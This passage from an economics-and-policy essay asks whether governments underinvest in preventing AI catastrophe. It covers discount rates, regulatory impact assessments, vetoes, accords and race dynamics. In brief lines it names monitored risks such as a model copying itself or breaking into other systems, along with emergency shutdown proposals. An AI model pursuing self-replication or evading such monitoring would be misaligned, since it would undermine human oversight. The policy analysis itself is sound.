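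Chevalier looks at asteroids for evidence. She estimates that the United States faces a yearly risk of about 2.4 in a million that an asteroid will destroy all or much of it, and guesses that recent work to detect and deflect asteroids has halved that risk. Over ten years, this lowers each American's chance of death by 1.2 in 100,000, which saves about 4,000 lives on average. The work cost about $3 billion on a generous estimate, or $0.75 million per life. Jones values a life saved over the same period at $7.5 million. If $0.75 million were the right value, the best amount to spend in the baseline would be zero, even under his original equations.

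Low spending on asteroid defence doesn't prove that people put little value on preventing extinction, because the government may have found a cheap way to reduce the risk. Similarly, someone who buys a $20 smoke alarm may value their life at far more than $20. Chevalier herself says the public may want more protection but find it hard to judge such small probabilities. In a 2023 survey she cites, only 9% of Americans thought NASA should not work on asteroid defence.

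She also notes that any one country's spending on AI safety would protect people everywhere, so each government has a reason to let others pay. Jones's model has a single decision-maker, so it leaves out this problem. A government counting only its own citizens would spend less than the world as a whole should want it to, even though prevention is no less valuable to the world.

### The comparison with Covid-19

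Jones begins his argument with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a disease that killed about 0.3% of the population. He thinks the risk from AI is at least that large. In earlier work with Robert Hall and Peter Klenow, he estimated that people would have given up 28% of a year's consumption to avoid all Covid-19 deaths, based on an early mortality estimate of 0.44%.

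Jones acknowledges that the comparison is loose. Much of the 4% came from people staying at home to protect themselves, and nobody gets that kind of direct benefit from paying for AI safety. Lashkari adds that the deaths and the costs of preventing them were much clearer in the pandemic. He suggests also comparing AI risk with climate change, where the probabilities are more predictable and the United States spends roughly 0.6% to 1.2% on prevention. That is much closer to Jones's $100 billion than to his baseline of 15.8%.

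The pandemic figures also leave out the model's most important input, the share of people whom the precautions saved. The 0.3% is the share who died despite the precautions. Without knowing how many more would have died otherwise, nobody can work out what the lost 4% of GDP achieved, or use it to estimate what the same sacrifice would achieve against AI.

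## What governments and politicians object to in practice

Premise 6 is that doubt about the probability of catastrophe is the real barrier to action. Official impact assessments and politicians' own explanations provide evidence on whether this is true, and on whether a discount rate has ever counted against an AI safety rule.

### Whether agencies have discounted the benefits

The European Commission estimated the costs and benefits of its AI Act before proposing it in 2021. A table from the draft assessment, reproduced in the Commission's *Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion* (2021), lists the benefit "Fewer risks to safety and fundamental rights" as "Not quantifiable". The table gives the costs in euros. For each AI application, a business would pay €6,000 to €7,000 upfront to meet the main requirements, and €3,000 to €7,500 to have its compliance verified. Because the Commission put no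 monetary value on the safety benefit, it had no figure for that benefit to discount.

The board, which reviews the Commission's assessments, had rejected an earlier draft in December 2020. It wanted to know whether fixed costs would keep small companies out of the market and whether developers would build some high-risk applications outside Europe. It also asked how officials would identify high risks reliably, but did not ask for a monetary value for safety. The final assessment may differ from the draft. It was mostly about narrower uses of AI because it came before legislators added duties for the most powerful general-purpose models.

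Analyses of AI regulation often seem to count only its costs. According to the UK government's *Evidence to support the analysis of impacts for artificial intelligence governance*, most focus on the cost of compliance, and the study behind the EU's assessment calculated nothing else. According to CEPS (2021), a research institute that worked on that study, another think tank used the study's figures in a paper that led to headlines that the law could cost Europe's economy $36 billion.

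The US Commerce Department proposed a rule for frontier AI in September 2024. Companies would have had to report quarterly on very large training runs and computing clusters, and then answer questions about their safety tests. The notice in the Federal Register (2024) estimates that at most 15 companies exceeded the thresholds and that the paperwork would take them 5,000 hours a year in total. It contains no estimate of the benefits and no discount rate.

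The choice of discount rate would have made no difference to a rule this cheap. At an assumed $200 an hour, a year of reporting costs $1 million. On Shulman and Thornley's figures for a catastrophe ten years away, the rule would break even if it lowered the probability of catastrophe by about 1 in 650 million at a 7% discount rate, or 1 in a billion at 2%. The department would still have needed a reason to think that reporting lowers the risk at all. It justified the rule on the grounds that the government needed the information for national defence, including test results on biological weapons and on whether a model could copy itself. The proposal rested on an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025.

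State fiscal analyses normally estimate only how a bill will affect the state's own budget, so they would not include the value of preventing a catastrophe.

In both the European and the American case, officials never reached the step where a discount rate applies, though these examples don't prove that no agency has ever discounted the benefits of an AI safety rule. Leaving a benefit out of the total can do more damage than discounting it, because a discounted benefit still has some value. Officials can still give weight to a benefit they can't price, as the EU did when it adopted the Act. They can also neglect a distant danger without using any formula, so the reasons they give matter.

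### The veto in California and the state laws that followed

In September 2024 Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, vetoed SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to test them for safety, include a way to shut them down, and accept legal liability for harms.

In his veto message, quoted in Digital Trends' *California governor vetoes expansive AI safety bill*, Newsom referred to "real threats posed by the technology" but said the bill was not the best way to protect people from them. He agreed with the bill's author that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. According to The Hill, his main objection was that rules for only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also thought the bill could hold back useful innovation. Michigan Public (2024)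 described a further worry about burdening California's leading AI companies while Silicon Valley competes in a global race.

Supporters of SB 1047 thought its burden was small. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that the safeguards mostly amounted to having a policy, publishing it and following it.

Newsom signed a different bill a year later. California and New York both passed laws in late 2025, and Shaw Local's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (2026) describes a nearly identical bill in Illinois. Developers with revenues above $500 million would have to publish how they measure catastrophic risk, apply industry standards and respond to safety incidents, and would have to follow what they published. The Illinois bill adds audits by outside firms. The state Senate passed it by 52 votes to 5 in May 2026.

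Newsom's change of position fits his stated reasons fairly well, since the law he accepted required less of companies than the bill he vetoed. It could also fit premise 6, because AI improved a good deal between the two bills and he may have come to think the danger more likely. But he had already called the threats real when he vetoed the first bill.

Supporters of the Illinois bill relied on recent evidence rather than distant forecasts. Scott Wisor of Secure AI, a nonprofit that campaigns for regulation, testified that three leading companies had found that their models could meaningfully help someone build a biological weapon. State legislators also pointed to the lack of federal action. The main objection was cost. Jeremy Kudon, who runs a coalition of start-ups and small AI companies, called the bill's audits an "expensive requirement" for firms with few or no lawyers.

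That objection is hard to reconcile with the $500 million threshold, which would exempt nearly every start-up. Kudon's stronger objection is that each state's additions would undermine a common national standard.

### The White House and Congress

In a December 2025 order (Federal Register, 2025), President Trump told the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He wrote that the United States is "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" and that its companies must be free to innovate. He objected that 50 sets of state rules would be hard to comply with, especially for start-ups, and that some would force models to give false answers. He did not mention catastrophic risk.

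By 2026 the White House was treating some of the dangers of AI as real. In June Trump ordered a voluntary system for the government to examine frontier models before release, apparently because of their cyber abilities, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). On 29 September he and the heads of six companies signed an accord on safety controls. Business Standard's *US AI accord* lists the four layers of controls: monitoring of models during training and use, an internal team to check that the monitoring works, an outside auditor, and a committee of independent board members. The monitoring covers cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems.

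The accord is not a law, and it sets no common testing method. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. But the signatories left room for later rules. The accord's text, as given in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), includes the statement that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". The signatories and advocates of regulation disagree mainly about who should enforce safety.

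Senators were meanwhile negotiating a law that would have let the commerce secretary demand proof that AI developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and send in government auditors (Reuters, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, 2026). John Thune, the Republican majority leader, thought Congress could do this without the US losing ground in the AI race. Trump said existing powers were enough. The talks had stalled by the end of September, and Everett and Gold, in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026), thought it unclear whether senators could even introduce a bill before the November election.

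Other senators tried to pass bills by unanimous consent, which a single objection can block. John Kennedy, a Republican, wanted every advanced model sold in the United States to have an emergency off switch, but Rand Paul, also a Republican, objected. *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (News, 2026) reports that Paul wanted Congress to understand the technology better first, and feared that such an open-ended rule would reach search engines and medical software. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) reports that a Republican objection also stopped a bill from Mark Warner, a Democrat. Because one objection was enough to stop each bill, these episodes show little about what the other senators thought.

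The table sorts the reasons behind three of these decisions.

| Decision | Risk is low or unproven | Rivals would gain | Cost to innovation | Rule is badly designed | Danger is too far off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Newsom's veto, 2024 | No | Perhaps | Yes | Yes | No |
| Trump's order on state laws, 2025 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Paul's objection, 2026 | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | No |

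None of the three gave distance in time as a reason, and only Paul came close to questioning the risk itself. If they meant what they said, their statements are evidence against premise 6. But politicians choose their public reasons carefully, and a governor who privately thought the risk was tiny might still find it easier to criticise a bill's design than to tell worried voters they were wrong.

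### When the cost to innovation is decisive

A defender of premise 6 could say that officials who complain about compliance costs must think catastrophe is unlikely, because they would hardly worry about those costs if they really believed that AI might kill everyone.

This argument is persuasive for cheap rules, but not for rules that slow the economy. Suppose a rule lowered American growth by 0.1 percentage points a year for ten years, after which output returned to its old path. If we take GDP as $31 trillion and ignore ordinary growth, the lost output would be worth about $1.1 trillion today at a 7% discount rate and $1.5 trillion at 2%. By Shulman and Thornley's figures for a catastrophe in ten years, the rule would have to lower the probability of that catastrophe by 0.17 percentage points to break even at 7%, or 0.14 points at 2%.

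Ord's estimate implies an AI risk of about 1% per decade, so the rule would have to remove around a sixth of it. An official could accept that figure and reasonably doubt that any available rule would do that much. Someone who put the risk at 20% would need the rule to remove less than a hundredth of it. Probability matters a great deal, as does the effect on growth, which nobody has measured for these laws. The discount rate matters little here because the costs are spread over the same decade as the risk.

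### Waiting for better evidence

Fruits, Sperry and Stout (2025) make a more formal case for studying the technology first, as Paul wishes to do. In *Comments of the International Center for Law & Economics*, they advised the White House to rely on existing laws against fraud, discrimination and unsafe products while it gathers evidence. They argue that waiting has "option value" because it can let a government avoid regulatory costs that it could not later undo.

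For example, suppose a rule would cost $8 billion and is equally likely to provide $25 billion of benefits in today's money or none. Adopting it now is worth $12.5 billion minus $8 billion, or $4.5 billion. If a year of research would reveal which case is true, the government could wait and pay only if the rule works. Waiting would be worth about $8.6 billion at a 2% discount rate and $8.8 billion at 7%.

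But a rule that starts later may protect people less. In this example, acting now is better if a year's delay would lose more than about a third of the benefit, and this threshold is almost the same at both discount rates. If the danger is six years away and protection builds up evenly, a year's delay loses only about a sixth of the benefit.

So the argument for waiting can succeed even with a short AI timeline if the research settles the matter quickly, but that is doubtful. The concerned experts and sceptics in the 2023 adversarial collaboration expected the answer to even one of their best questions to settle very little. When Kennedy turned down Paul's offer of a committee to study superintelligence, he made the simpler objection that another study could delay action further. A catastrophe is also even harder to undo than a regulation, so a government that acts early keeps an option open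 too.

### Competition and free-riding

The race with China is a reason to doubt that caution by one country would work. If the United States slowed down and China did not, the danger might arrive from elsewhere at nearly the same time. Δp, the reduction in the probability of catastrophe from American caution, would then be close to zero, however high that probability was.

This argument holds only if it matters who builds the AI. If advanced AI would escape control whoever built it, winning the race would give no protection. A president who wants to win must therefore think that the danger is small, that American developers would be safer, or that a rival's control of the technology would be nearly as bad as a catastrophe. The last two beliefs don't require any doubt about the probability of catastrophe.

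Shulman and Thornley add that when developers compete, the one who most underestimates the danger is the most likely to go ahead. Suppose five developers judge the risk independently, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that a dangerous system is safe. The chance that at least one of them releases it is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%. With 20 developers, it is 88%.

A country that pays for safety shares the benefit with everyone else. Ord points out that the $400 billion package would fail a cost-benefit test in Britain, which has about a fifth as many people as the United States and values a life at about £2 million (about $2.60 million). On those figures, the package's benefit to Britain is around $50 billion at a 7% discount rate and only about $85 billion even at 1.5%, the Treasury's rate for health and life. Britain would gain at either rate if it paid a tenth of the cost and other countries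 paid the rest.

Thornley suggests that countries could form a coalition to share the cost. He takes some hope from the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that it succeeded partly because cutting the harmful chemicals would have been worthwhile for the United States even if it had acted alone. The $10 billion for AI might also be worthwhile for a single country, since Britain could pay all of it and break even at a 7% discount rate by lowering the probability of catastrophe by about 1 in 5,000. Restrictions on development are a harder case, because a country that accepts them may also lose business to others.

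### Company leaders who believe the danger is real

If doubt about the probability of catastrophe were the only barrier to stopping AI development, developers who lost that doubt would stop. The behavior of AI company heads partly tests this. In September 2026, Reuters reported that leaders of some of the largest companies had called for slower development. It also reported that Jacob Coxon had just resigned from Anthropic, and that he said he left partly because the developers sincerely think AI could wipe out humanity before the decade is over.

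Those companies are still training new models even though they believe in the risk. Their concern has had some effect, since Anthropic told the public that its Mythos model was too powerful for general release.

These leaders may keep building AI despite fearing it because a company that stops alone might only lose its place to a less careful rival. That would also explain why they want everyone to slow down together. They may also expect great benefits from AI. In Bostrom's model, a person who cares only about people now alive should accept a 10% risk of extinction at any of the discount rates considered earlier, so someone could sincerely fear AI and still build it. Money and status may also motivate them, and some critics suspect that talk of extinction is partly advertising.

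Ministers don't earn a company's profits, so the test is less informative about them. But they face the same problem of acting alone, and a minister who became convinced of the danger could still decide that national restrictions would achieve nothing.

### Elections and lobbying

Politicians may also care about a shorter period than the public does. Metaculus's forecast for the first general AI system is October 2032. Before then, every seat in the House of Representatives comes up for election three times. If a member has an 80% chance of winning each time, the chance of still being in office is about 51%. A member who cared only about results during their time in office would in effect discount a benefit in 2032 at about 12% a year. Premise 2 could therefore fail for members of the House even if it holds for the public.

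Voters may give politicians little credit for prevention. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra's *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009) compares US election returns with government spending on natural disasters. Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on relief after a disaster, but not for spending on preparation. Healy and Malhotra estimated that $1 of preparation prevented about $15 of later damage.

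Ordinary discounting can't explain such a gap. At a 7% rate, $15 of avoided damage is worth only $1 today if it is 40 years away. A more likely explanation is that voters notice relief cheques but not floods that were prevented. The finding applies best to smaller AI disasters, such as a large cyberattack, after which a government could hand out relief. After extinction, no voters would be left to reward relief spending, and a politician who believed in that danger would want to prevent it to protect their own life.

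The events of September 2026 fit the idea that politicians respond to what voters can see. Coxon's resignation made the news, and within days *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their AI bill, even though expert estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe had hardly moved that week.

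Surveys suggest that many people already accept the danger is real. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of May 2023, 61% of Americans said AI could threaten humanity's future and 22% disagreed. That poll is old, and it didn't measure how soon people expected the danger or what they would give up to reduce it. People who agree that AI threatens humanity can still base their votes on other issues, such as fuel prices. Legislators' votes are better evidence of what legislators will accept, and the 52–5 vote in Illinois suggests that modest rules can win broad support.

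Companies lobby both for and against AI regulation. OpenAI and Anthropic testified for the Illinois bill, and OpenAI wanted similar state laws to add up to a national standard. Large companies can afford audits and benefit from having one set of rules, so their support for modest laws doesn't mean they would support strict ones. The federal proposal senators were discussing would also have stopped states from enforcing some of their own AI laws. It is hard to tell how much this lobbying changed the outcome.

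### Whether cost-benefit arguments persuade anyone

Shulman and Thornley think that cost-benefit analysis is a realistic way to get governments to act, because governments already use it and the policies it supports would benefit people now alive. Ord thinks it has some influence on civil servants who make routine decisions, but little on the people who matter most, politicians and voters, many of whom find it boring or even repellent. He adds that officials usually distrust an analysis that bases a large spending decision on guesses, as this one does.

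The examples in this section mostly support his claim. Newsom, Trump, Paul and Kennedy argued about innovation, rivals, bad drafting and human control, and none of them cited a calculation of lives saved.

Thornley replies that an advocate can use cost-benefit analysis to decide which policies deserve funding without relying on it to persuade people. The advocate could instead talk to voters about their children. This is a fair answer, but the advocate would still need another argument for every politician who isn't moved by the first.

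Ord may also underrate how much numbers matter when only one side has them. The $36 billion cost estimate for the EU's law made headlines, and the Commission's reviewers sent back its draft partly over costs. A credible estimate of the benefits might have changed both discussions. To produce one, an agency would have to estimate how much its rule lowers the probability of catastrophe, and defend that figure against people who think nobody can know it.
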